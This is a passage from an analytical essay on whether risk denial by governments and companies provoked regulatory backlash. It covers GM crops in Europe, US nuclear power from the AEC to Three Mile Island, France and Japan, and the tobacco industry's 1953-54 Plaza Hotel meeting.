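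Comparing governments leads to the same conclusion. If false reassurance about beef had turned governments against GM crops, the law should have become strictest in Britain, where officials had given that reassurance. But Tony Blair's government supported field trials and did not sign the moratorium declaration, and British rejection came mainly through the supermarkets. Austria was among the first countries to ban GM maize, in early 1997, but did not find BSE in its own cattle until 2001.

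### Tait's account

Joyce Tait, a University of Edinburgh researcher who interviewed managers and policymakers throughout the 1980s and 1990s, describes events from the companies' perspective. In *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops in Europe*, she dates the start of the trouble to well before anyone reassured the public about soya, and attributes only a small part of it to arrogance.

By the mid-1980s the agrochemical companies were running out of easy discoveries. Their older pesticides had gone off patent, and GM crops offered a way back to high profits. Seed and food companies were also interested, but the chemical companies took the lead because they had the most money and the strongest motive. They were much less attentive to consumers than the food companies, had poor public relations, and were already a target for environmentalists.

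Regulators then had to decide whether to treat a GM crop like a new plant variety or a new pesticide, and they chose the pesticide model. Tait asked one regulator whether he realised that this would favour multinationals over small seed companies. He replied that this was a good thing, because a small company couldn't afford to clean up if something went wrong. The United States applied its existing laws to the finished product, whatever method the breeder had used, while the EU wrote new law for the process of genetic modification and required each crop to be assessed individually.

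The companies cooperated willingly with strict oversight because they expected it to reassure a sceptical public and expected the rules to relax as evidence of safety built up. On this account, the industry accepted precaution before there was much controversy, which fits badly with the idea that it dismissed every concern.

By the early to mid-1990s, with the first products nearly ready, managers were losing patience with slow approvals. They also suspected that the rules were increasing the alarm they were meant to calm, since people could reasonably ask why a safe product needed so much caution. So they lobbied for a system more like the American one, but they didn't get it, and Tait thinks the effort, if anything, hardened public attitudes. Wiedemann and Schütz's mobile phone experiment gives the managers' suspicion some support, because hearing about precautions could make participants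 more worried. But European consumers knew very little about GM regulation. The PABE groups often assumed that there was hardly any, so it is hard to see how the rules could have frightened them directly. If the precautions did increase alarm, it was probably by giving campaigners and politicians an argument.

The companies' commercial choices made matters worse. Monsanto began with glyphosate-resistant crops because it could sell farmers both the seed and the weedkiller. Pest-resistant crops were easier to justify to the public because they could reduce spraying, and in the late 1980s people advised the companies to make that argument. Most of the companies felt unable to, because the crops would reduce sales of their own insecticides. They had also insisted since the 1950s that pesticides were safe when used as recommended, so they could hardly advertise using less of them as a benefit.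 Their past reassurances about pesticides had thus left them without an honest selling point for the new crops, an effect of denial that the backlash claim doesn't usually include.

Monsanto sold few insecticides and could move faster than its rivals, which alarmed them so much that they criticised it in public. Companies then rushed to buy seed firms at inflated prices, and worked on seeds whose crops would not reproduce, so that farmers would have to buy new seed each year. Managers saw little difference between these seeds and the hybrid seed that farmers already bought annually. Campaigners called them "terminator" seeds and cited them as proof that a few multinationals meant to control the world's food. Tait argues that each decision made sense inside the company that made it, but that nobody was managing how the decisions looked together.

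She doubts that a softer approach would have changed the outcome, because opponents objected on ideological grounds. In such conflicts, people treat information as propaganda, compensation as bribery and concessions as a reason to ask for more. She thinks both sides misrepresented the evidence, but that in the public debate anything with an industry connection was dismissed while campaigners' figures went unchallenged. She allows that earlier and better public engagement might have reduced the influence of the most strident groups.

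That concession matters because Tait and PABE mostly describe different people. Her pessimism concerns organised opponents, whom nobody expected to win over. The PABE participants were undecided and thought the campaigners were biased too ("they always exaggerate but at least they ask the questions", one remarked). Candour could have helped with these participants even if it was useless with Greenpeace. Tait's interviewees also had an interest in remembering that they had little choice, but her chronology doesn't depend on their motives. The EU's first GM law dates from 1990, six years before the exposure over beef and eight before Monsanto's campaign. Reassurance can at most explain why the system tightened, not why Europe began with a separate, more cautious one.

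### When opinion moved

The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, has asked about biotechnology since 1991. In *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2002* (2003), George Gaskell, Nick Allum and Sally Stares traced the balance between people who expected biotechnology to improve their lives and people who expected it to make them worse. Optimism declined throughout the 1990s, then recovered by 2002 to roughly its level at the start of the 1990s. The decline began before GM soya reached Europe and while British ministers were still saying beef was safe, so neither the soya's arrival nor the ministers' later reversal can have started it.

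Support for GM food fits the popular story better. Between 1996 and 1999 it fell in nearly every member state, in many by a large margin. But interviewers collected the 1996 answers in October and November, seven months after the announcement about BSE, so they should already have reflected any immediate damage. Something other than that immediate damage pushed support down over the next three years. Perhaps the distrust had little effect on views of GM food until the food itself arrived, unlabelled, and gave people something specific to distrust. Or press coverage and campaigns, with BSE as their best example, may have caused most of the fall. The surveys can't distinguish between these two explanations.

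After 1999 support recovered somewhat, more for crops than for food, while the law kept tightening. The recovery didn't last, and by 2010, eleven years after Shapiro's apology, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one. In a 2019 survey only 27 per cent of respondents picked GM ingredients as a food concern, whereas 66 per cent had said they were worried in 2010. Some of that fall comes from the wording, because the 2019 survey asked people to choose from a list. Still, the strictness of the law fairly clearly didn't follow public opinion from year to year.

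### The same seeds in America

If reassurance were enough to cause a backlash, the United States should have had one. American officials were, if anything, more dismissive of the hazard of GM crops than European ones. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates most food, said it knew of no meaningful general difference between GM and other foods, and it required no special label. American farmers began planting Roundup Ready soya in 1996, and within two decades over nine-tenths of the country's soya was GM. Congress did not pass a national disclosure law until 2016.

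The United States even had a food scare that could have provoked a backlash. In September 2000 campaigners found taco shells containing StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals because it might cause allergies. Food companies recalled hundreds of products and StarLink left the market, but the country did not impose a moratorium on GM crops.

Many Americans distrusted GM food too. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 57 per cent said it was unsafe to eat and 37 per cent said it was safe. US law nevertheless stayed permissive for years, partly because few people realised they were eating GM food and partly because farmers and exporters had a great deal to lose from restrictions. European farmers had less to lose because they grew few GM crops.

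In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel treats the contrast between Europe and the United States over GM food as part of a wider change, arguing that Europe became the more cautious of the two after about 1990. He attributes much of the difference to regulators' records. Europeans had seen their authorities fail over BSE and other food scandals, so they had little faith in official approval of GM food. American food regulators had no failure of that size. Vogel adds that European politicians and officials became more willing to act on public fears, and that EU law came to accept precaution as a ground for restriction while American agencies relied more on formal risk assessment.

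Vogel's explanation works well for the late 1990s, when Europe tightened its rules and America didn't. It is weaker on Austria and on the original split, since the 1990 law came before most of the failures he describes. It does give denial a role, but not the one in the popular story, because the damaging denial came from the British government and was about beef. Monsanto then gave its own assurances to a public that had recently seen similar ones proved wrong. In the trust experiments, bad news did more damage to industries that people already disliked. Reassurance may likewise provoke people mainly where they already have a reason to disbelieve it.

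### Right about health, wrong about certainty

On food safety, the companies and officials were largely right. Tait wrote in 2009 that there was no well-supported evidence of risk to people or the environment, despite heavy investment in research. In 2016 the American National Academies reviewed the studies and found no substantiated evidence that GM foods then on sale were less safe than other foods. The environmental record is more mixed. British farm trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and spring oilseed rape than in conventional fields, but more in GM maize. Weeds resistant to glyphosate have since become a serious problem for American farmers.

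This doesn't fit the sequence that the backlash claim describes, because no accident or leaked memo ever showed that GM soya was harmful. Being right gave the companies little protection. The PABE groups objected to overstated certainty. "We have found no harm" was a fair summary of the evidence in 1996, but "It is safe" claimed knowledge of long-term effects that nobody had yet. It was an overstatement even though it turned out to be right. The Southwood committee had drawn the same distinction in its warning about beef, but ministers failed to preserve it.

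Good safety results also make Europe's rules look more like backlash. Tait accepts that caution was reasonable in the 1980s, when little was known, but objects that the rules became more onerous as the evidence improved. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) write in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that developing a GM product under these rules often costs several tens of millions of euros, which in effect keeps out everyone except large multinationals. The rules therefore favour the largest corporations, despite public fears of corporate control of food.

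Many Europeans had never objected to GM crops mainly on grounds of health. They asked who benefited, who had made the decisions, and why they had no choice about eating them. Toxicology can't answer those questions, but labelling does give people a choice. The 0.9 per cent labelling rule is therefore harder to call a backlash than the moratorium on approvals, though both went beyond any harm that scientists had shown.

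### Gene editing and the old rules

The 2001 law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) is now changing for some plants. New genomic techniques include gene editing, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fell under the GMO law. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted them on 17 June 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1388. They entered into force on 16 July 2026 but apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GMO rules cover gene-edited plants.

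The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 is for plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once the authorities have verified this, they treat the plant like any other. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a GMO risk assessment, an authorisation and a label. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* explains that transgenic plants, which carry genes from species they could not breed with, stay under the existing law. That law therefore still covers Monsanto's soya. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

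The text shows clear traces of the 1990s dispute. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that Parliament insisted on excluding plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides from category 1. The industry began with those two traits. Category 1 seed will carry a label, however, but the food made from it need not, which recreates for these plants the situation that angered people about soya.

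National governments remain divided. When the Council of the EU adopted its position in spring 2026, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Governments can also still ban the cultivation of older GM crops. In February 2026 the EU's top court upheld Italy's ban on growing MON 810, a pest-resistant Monsanto maize (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified*, 2026).

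Two lawsuits now challenge the new regulation. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, by GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM crops, reported in September 2026 that the EU courts had registered one case from Slovakia and another from a group led by a German organic breeding association. According to SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports Slovakia's case, Slovakia argues that all NGT plants are GMOs under the 2018 ruling. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, complained that the regulation in effect told people "everything is fine" without evidence (TASR, *PM Fico*), an objection the PABE groups would have recognised.

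## Did early claims of nuclear safety cost the industry public trust?

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both assured the public that nuclear power was safe and licensed the reactors. Congress created the AEC in 1946. It built and tested the country's nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it both promoted and regulated private nuclear power. It withheld unwelcome safety findings several times, and when they came out it lost the confidence of many scientists, judges and state politicians. It is much less clear that this loss of confidence brought down the industry. Utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, and polls taken after the main revelations still showed most Americans in favour of building more.

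### One agency with two tasks

Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, calls the functions of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's safety work. Officials in the 1950s feared that the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. AEC commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was unnecessary regulation, which might kill the new industry at birth.

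Utilities were less eager because reactors cost more than coal plants and private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful anyone was. In 1957 he threatened to stop work on a plant unless the government provided more insurance, and Congress added $500 million that year through the Price-Anderson Act. The companies were thus fairly candid about the hazard when they needed insurance. According to Walker, the AEC never promised that an accident couldn't happen either. It mostly denied the risk by calling the chance remote, though the evidence was weaker than the public knew, and it concealed some of its own experts' doubts.

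An early example is Fermi 1, an experimental reactor that a group of utilities wanted to build within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. In 1956 the AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the public would be safe. The AEC refused to show the report to the governor of Michigan, and approved construction by three votes to one. Congress responded in 1957 with a law that made the advisers' reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor. Nobody had been hurt, so harm can't explain the law, and concealment clearly can. But publishing safety advice is reasonable in any case, so the law was hardly a backlash. (Some of the reactor's fuel did melt in 1966, without endangering the public.)

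In the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Thomas Wellock divides the industry's efforts to win trust into three phases. Until about 1970 the message was "trust the experts". During the 1970s it became "trust the numbers", and since 1979 the industry has tried to earn trust by running its plants well. In the first phase, industry leaders welcomed public hearings because they expected more information to reassure people, but the hearings later gave opponents one of their best platforms.

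### The worst case, published and withheld

Before voting on the insurance, Congress wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually called WASH-740. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), the scientists imagined a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts, about thirty miles from a large city, that had run for 180 days and built up a nearly full load of radioactive material.

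They then considered three hypothetical accidents, in which the harm depended mostly on whether the containment building, a gas-tight shell around the reactor, held. In the first, it held, and probably nobody outside would have been harmed. In the second, the radioactive gases and iodine escaped with a little of the strontium, and up to 900 people would have died. In the third, half of all the radioactive material escaped. Depending on the weather, this would have killed between zero and 3,400 people, injured up to 43,000 and done up to $7 billion of damage.

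Nobody could calculate how likely the third accident was. Some experts refused to guess. Others put it between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, figures that the scientists said had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Taking the most pessimistic guess, a hundred reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident gives

100 × 1/100,000 × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year,

or roughly one chance in fifty million for each American. The chance of dying in a car accident was about one in 5,000.

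The AEC candidly published these findings, and at first this seems to have done little damage. Walker (1992) reports in *Containing the Atom* that opponents of three proposed plants in the early 1960s rarely mentioned the study. Nuclear engineers did complain that people quoted it out of context.

When the insurance came up for renewal in 1964, Congress asked for an update. Utilities now wanted reactors of about 1,000 megawatts. The Brookhaven team assumed that the core of such a reactor melted, every safety system failed and the containment had a large hole in it. They told the AEC that radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania and that the consequences would be forty to a hundred times worse than those estimated in 1957. But the damage figure they later wrote down, $17 billion, was only about two and a half times the old one.

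Probability estimates did not settle how safe reactors were. Consultants examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and could say with 95 per cent confidence only that a reactor's yearly chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500. That is about the limit simple statistics gives for a record without any catastrophe. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 1/500. Experts judged the yearly chance to be perhaps one in a billion, two million times lower than that limit.

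If the AEC assumed that the containment would hold, nobody outside the plant needed federal insurance, but assuming that it would fail would give the coal lobby and local opponents a frightening number to use. Commissioner John Palfrey wanted to publish the results. He argued that the AEC was calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too big for manufacturers to accept. Industry representatives wanted the results withheld, and they won. In June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a letter saying that accidents had become less likely but that the consequences could be "substantially more" than in 1957. Another commissioner, James Ramey, persuaded a trade journal not to mention the study.

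The AEC did not release the papers until 1973, under pressure from campaigners. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the update's estimate as 45,000 deaths. But Walker writes that the Brookhaven team decided not to estimate casualties, so the number probably comes from working papers rather than a finished draft.

Walker thinks the AEC's letter was accurate and that scientists lost no vital insight. He may be right, but the public lost the chance to hear the figures with an explanation of their assumptions. The 1957 study caused little stir for years, whereas campaigners treated the withheld update as proof of a cover-up. This comparison favours candour, but not conclusively, because Americans were far more suspicious of their government in 1973 than in 1957, and the update might have stopped some reactors if the AEC had published it in 1965.

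### The hearings on emergency cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core quickly or the fuel may melt. In 1967 an AEC task force conceded that a melted core in one of the new large reactors could break through the containment. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which the AEC had hardly tested.

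In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests mainly cast doubt on the computer programs that predicted how emergency cooling would work. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the results quiet, even from its oversight committee in Congress, while it wrote interim standards. In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held a press conference about the tests, and two national television networks reported it that evening.

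The AEC hoped that national hearings would settle the matter. They opened in January 1972, took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* describes how the threat of a lawsuit forced the AEC to hand over internal memos. In one, two AEC reviewers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had objected that nobody knew enough about the cooling systems to rely on them when licensing reactors. Colmar testified that the interim standards were "a triumph of hope over reason". A metallurgist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory read out the names of 28 colleagues who, he said, shared his doubts. Milton Shaw, the head of reactor development, admitted that his office censored laboratory reports. An AEC lawyer accidentally gave the other side a list of hints for witnesses, which included "Never disagree with established policy".

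That account is sympathetic to the critics, but Walker, writing for the regulator, makes much the same complaint. He thinks that the AEC should have openly acknowledged the problem and taken time to study it, and that its haste made the critics' accusations more believable.

The AEC was probably closer to the truth about the engineering than its opponents were. The final rule made only small, though important, changes to the interim standards, and later tests in a small working reactor went better than the computer programs had predicted. But as with GM soya, officials claimed more certainty than they had. Here they also hid the reasons for doubt, and Shaw's office penalised some of the people who spoke up. In Slovic's study, cover-ups were among the items most damaging to trust.

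### Rasmussen's numbers

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to calculate the accident probabilities that WASH-740 had left to guesswork. His team, which included AEC staff, listed the ways an accident could start and the safety systems that might then fail, and multiplied the probabilities. To use invented numbers, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling fails one time in 100 and the containment fails one time in ten, the chance of all three in a given year is one in a million. This multiplication is valid only if nothing makes the systems fail together. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including systems meant to back each other up. Rasmussen's team tried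 to allow for such common causes, but critics thought they had missed many.

The report appeared in October 1975 and put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Four years earlier, AEC staff had estimated the chance of a major core accident at one in 100 million, so the new figure was about 5,000 times higher. More reassuringly, the report found that most meltdowns would kill few people or none, because the containment would usually hold back most of the radioactivity or delay its release. Its worst case was 3,300 prompt deaths, according to the *Introductory Note* by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power. That is almost the same as the 1957 estimate, but Rasmussen's team put the chance of such an accident at one in a billion.

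| Study | Reactor | Containment in the worst case | Chance of the worst case, per reactor-year | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740, 1957 | Imaginary, 100–200 megawatts | Half of the radioactive material escapes | Guesses from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | 3,400 deaths, $7 billion |
| Update, 1965 (withheld) | Imaginary, 1,000 megawatts | Has a large hole; every safety system fails | At most 1 in 500 from records; perhaps 1 in a billion from judgement | $17 billion; deaths disputed |
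| Rasmussen, 1975 | Two real plants, about 800 and 1,100 megawatts | Fails in some sequences, with calculated odds | About 1 in a billion | 3,300 prompt deaths, with cancers later |

Most people knew the report through its summary, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stated that non-nuclear events were "about 10,000 times more likely" to kill large numbers of people than nuclear plants were. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. Plane crashes cause nearly all their deaths at once, but radiation can cause fatal cancers decades later, and the report's own worst case included tens of thousands of such deaths. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the report's method but found that the report greatly understated its uncertainty and that the summary described it poorly. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979,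 two months before the country's worst reactor accident.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment held, and by one estimate only 14 or 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, although Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The dispute over the summary may have distracted people from this more useful finding.

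For days after the Three Mile Island accident began in 1979, officials and company experts contradicted each other, and Walker thinks they often looked "inept, deceptive, or both". He also says that neither the regulators nor the industry had called such an accident impossible, only so unlikely that it was nearly incredible. Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman, in their essay *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause …?* (2011), say the industry had assured Americans it couldn't happen. Walker is probably right about the wording, but many people had evidently taken "nearly incredible" to mean "impossible".

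After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences, then resumed full-power licensing in August 1980. It required better training for operators, put at least two of its own inspectors at each plant and made utilities plan for evacuating the area within ten miles. Most of these rules corrected faults that the accident had exposed, so they look proportionate. The evacuation rule also let states obstruct plants they didn't want. New York refused to take part in planning for Shoreham, a completed reactor on Long Island, which never went into commercial service. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, across the border in New Hampshire, but the NRC changed its rule and licensed the plant. The NRC licensed over forty other reactors in the nine years after August 1980.

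### Restrictions that accidents don't explain

Several restrictions date from before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a laboratory funded by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), claimed that the permitted radiation from nuclear plants could cause thousands of cancers a year. Most specialists thought they greatly exaggerated the risk, and most plants were releasing less than 3 per cent of the permitted amount. In 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed limits about a hundred times tighter, partly to reassure the public. This looks like backlash in the strict sense, because the AEC was responding to distrust more than to evidence of harm. Many critics still doubted that the AEC would enforce the new limits.

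In the same year, a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act" and required the agency to review the wider environmental effects of each reactor. This requirement did not depend on public opinion.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to the NRC. Critics had long said that the AEC had a conflict of interest, and this distrust was the argument for the split. But the split was only partly a concession to critics. President Nixon had asked for a new agency because of the 1973 oil embargo, and he hoped it would license reactors faster.

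In 1976 California's legislature barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, and several other states later passed limits. The AEC's record gave legislators grounds for scepticism. In 1970 the agency had announced a permanent waste store in an old salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, before studying the geology properly, and it had to give up the plan two years later. But the waste problem was real, and the United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel. Voters were more favourable to nuclear power than legislators were. Californians rejected a stricter ballot measure in June 1976 by about two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November.

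### Orders, costs and demand

Hultman and Koomey (May 2013), in *Three Mile Island*, calculate that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The collapse had begun years before the accident, so the accident can't have caused it.

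They give more weight to demand in their 2011 essay. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, then by around 3 per cent after the oil shocks. Utilities usually keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak times, but they had 35 per cent more by 1975 and at least 30 per cent more until 1984. Interest rates also reached about 20 per cent around 1980, which was ruinous for anyone borrowing for ten years to build a power station.

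Reactor costs were also rising. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors at fixed prices to create a market, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Utilities then ordered much larger designs that nobody had operated, and some builders started work with only a tenth of the design finished. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that the inflation-adjusted construction cost per kilowatt of American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 roughly tripled, even among those finished before the Three Mile Island accident. The physicist M. V. Ramana argues that the industry's broken promises about cost also reduced public support.

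These figures rule out the accident as the original cause of the decline, but they don't rule out earlier distrust. Opponents who had learned to doubt the AEC fought licences in hearings and courts, and the resulting delays and redesigns cost money. Some of what looks like a purely economic failure may therefore have begun with the AEC's secrecy, but probably not most of it. The average time to get a construction permit grew from about a year in 1965 to over eighteen months in 1970, before the cooling tests became public, because the AEC's caseload had grown by about 600 per cent and its regulatory staff by only 50 per cent. A utility with a third more capacity than it needs also has little reason to finish a reactor, whether or not the public trusts nuclear power.

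Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that Three Mile Island turned opinion against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet. Orders for new reactors had practically stopped before the accident, though it may well have delayed a recovery.

### Fear of bombs and distrust of government

Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, told the same workshop that fear of the atom is older than nuclear power. Stories about mad scientists with atomic weapons appeared soon after the discovery of radium, and Hiroshima gave the fear a real basis. In the 1950s, fallout from bomb tests made Americans worry about small doses of radiation. The first widespread protests against power plants followed, and in 1963 and 1964 they helped stop one plant in New York City and another near the San Andreas fault.

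Fear of weapons therefore competes with denial as an explanation, but the two aren't fully independent. The AEC ran the American weapons tests, and Weart thinks the government's secrecy and "Father knows best" attitude made the public angrier about fallout and led people to distrust the agency. Americans heard from that same agency about both fallout and nuclear power, whereas Europeans had to extend their distrust from beef to soya.

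Trust in government was also falling for other reasons, above all the Vietnam War. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time fell from 77 per cent in 1964 to 36 per cent in 1974. After a debate between a radiation expert from Brookhaven and a critic of the AEC, one student said the expert sounded good but couldn't be believed because "he works for the government."

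Public support for nuclear power itself fell much later. In 1975, after the hearings and the release of the withheld study, a Harris poll found 63 per cent of Americans in favour of building more nuclear plants and 19 per cent against. Support was 57 per cent and opposition 31 per cent by the autumn of 1978, and 52 and 42 per cent just after Three Mile Island. Another survey after the accident was the first to find more opponents than supporters of new plants, though most people didn't want to close existing ones. In Gallup polls, the share of people opposed to a plant within five miles of their home rose from 45 per cent in 1976 to 60 per cent in 1979 and 73 per cent in 1986, the year of Chernobyl. The oil crisis had made nuclear power look more necessary by 1975, so these polls may understate the damage from the AEC's secrecy. They still suggest that the exposure of that secrecy mainly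 angered people who were following the subject closely, and that accidents had more effect on everyone else.

### France and Japan

French officials repeatedly assured the public that nuclear power was safe, and the country kept building reactors. In 1974 the government announced a large reactor programme without a vote in parliament, and within about fifteen years nuclear plants supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. Many people objected. A protester died in 1977 at a demonstration against a fast breeder reactor near Lyon, and in 1981 the new president, François Mitterrand, cancelled a plant in Brittany after years of local resistance.

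The best test came in May 1986, when the French agriculture ministry announced that France was far enough from Chernobyl to have been totally spared its radioactivity. Measurements contradicted this within days, and the affair became a lasting national scandal. France still finished the reactors it was building and later began three more. The state owned the utility, the country had little fuel of its own, and local governments and courts had few ways to block a plant. In the United States, opponents could turn to federal hearings, the courts or state politicians. The main legal response in France was a 2006 law that created an independent regulator and gave the public a right to information about nuclear safety. Construction costs also rose in France, which had no accident like Three Mile Island, so American distrust can't be the only reason reactors became expensive.

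In Japan, denial of risk helped cause the Fukushima accident. For decades the government and utilities told the towns near nuclear plants that a severe accident wouldn't happen. In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike its Fukushima Daiichi plant, but the company built no new defences. A tsunami about that high hit the plant in March 2011, and three reactor cores melted.

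In 2012, a parliamentary commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and concluded that utilities had captured their regulators. The government's inquiry blamed a "safety myth". TEPCO later admitted that it had feared new precautions would alarm the public and suggest that its plants hadn't been safe before. The mobile phone experiment suggests that this fear had some basis. But TEPCO's earlier assurances meant that it couldn't make its plants safer without contradicting itself.

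By May 2012 every Japanese reactor had shut down, and none ran between September 2013 and August 2015. Japan also took regulation away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as Congress had done in 1974. Weart told the workshop that the accident caused no deaths from radiation, while reactor shutdowns around the world led to an estimated 30,000 early deaths from air pollution. Japan has since attributed one worker's fatal lung cancer to the radiation. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and the inquiries had shown that nobody could rely on the safety assessments of the other plants either, so the response looks excessive only if judged by deaths alone. A country that had always been frank about the risk might have closed its reactors too, though perhaps not for so long.

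Japan and the United States are now trying to expand nuclear power. In 2025 Japan dropped its aim of minimizing its use of nuclear power, and in January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the company's first restart since the Fukushima accident. That month Japan's nuclear regulator suspended its review of another company's plant, Hamaoka, because the owner may have chosen earthquake data that made the risk look smaller.

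American support for nuclear energy rose from 44 per cent in 2016 to 61 per cent in 2025, according to Gallup. Wellock thinks airlines regained public trust through long stretches without a major accident, and that the same approach is best for nuclear power. He also warns that an accident could easily undo this trust, as trust asymmetry would predict. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within eighteen months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. A 2024 law had already required the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. That change restores a little of the double task of promoting and regulating nuclear power, which Congress ended in 1974.

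## What did denial cost the tobacco companies, and what did it gain them?

British ministers who said beef was safe and American officials who said reactors were safe mostly believed it. The American cigarette companies told the public for decades that nobody had proved smoking dangerous, while their own scientists were finding that it was. Lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions of internal pages, so historians can compare their public statements with what they knew. It is still hard to tell how much the denial contributed to later regulation, because cigarettes kill about 480,000 Americans a year and harsh restrictions would make sense even if the companies had been honest from the start.

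### The Plaza Hotel meeting

By the end of 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In one, published in 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham compared 684 American lung cancer patients with similar people who did not have the disease. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found the same link in Britain. In December 1953 Wynder reported that painting tobacco tar on the backs of mice caused tumours. Magazines covered the findings, and cigarette sales and share prices fell.

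Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, invited the heads of the other big companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December, and only Liggett declined. The companies' heads had stopped meeting in 1939 because of a price-fixing conviction, according to *Written Direct*, the historian Allan Brandt's testimony in a later government lawsuit. The executives wanted a committee to publicise favourable health information. John Hill, the head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, doubted that people would believe companies that simply called the danger unproven. He advised them to pay for research instead, and they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. PBS's *A Council of War* quotes a memo in which Hill & Knowlton regretted that nobody could "stop people from being interested in their health".

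The companies also agreed not to present their cigarettes as less risky than a rival's. They had made such claims for years, and Camel had advertised its popularity with doctors. A company that competed on safety would have had to hint at a danger, so the agreement removed one of the few commercial reasons for candour.

On 4 January 1954 the companies ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers in 258 cities. They described people's health as "a basic responsibility", said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to help pay for research. Two months later George Weissman, a Philip Morris vice-president, said the industry would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew it was selling a harmful product.

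A call for more research is hard to oppose, because scientists can always study a question further. But a former Hill & Knowlton employee with no scientific background ran the research committee, and industry lawyers oversaw it. Its grants went mainly to basic cancer biology, not to the effects of smoking. Brandt was a paid witness for the government. The companies maintained at the trial that they had kept their promises, but the judge largely agreed with Brandt.

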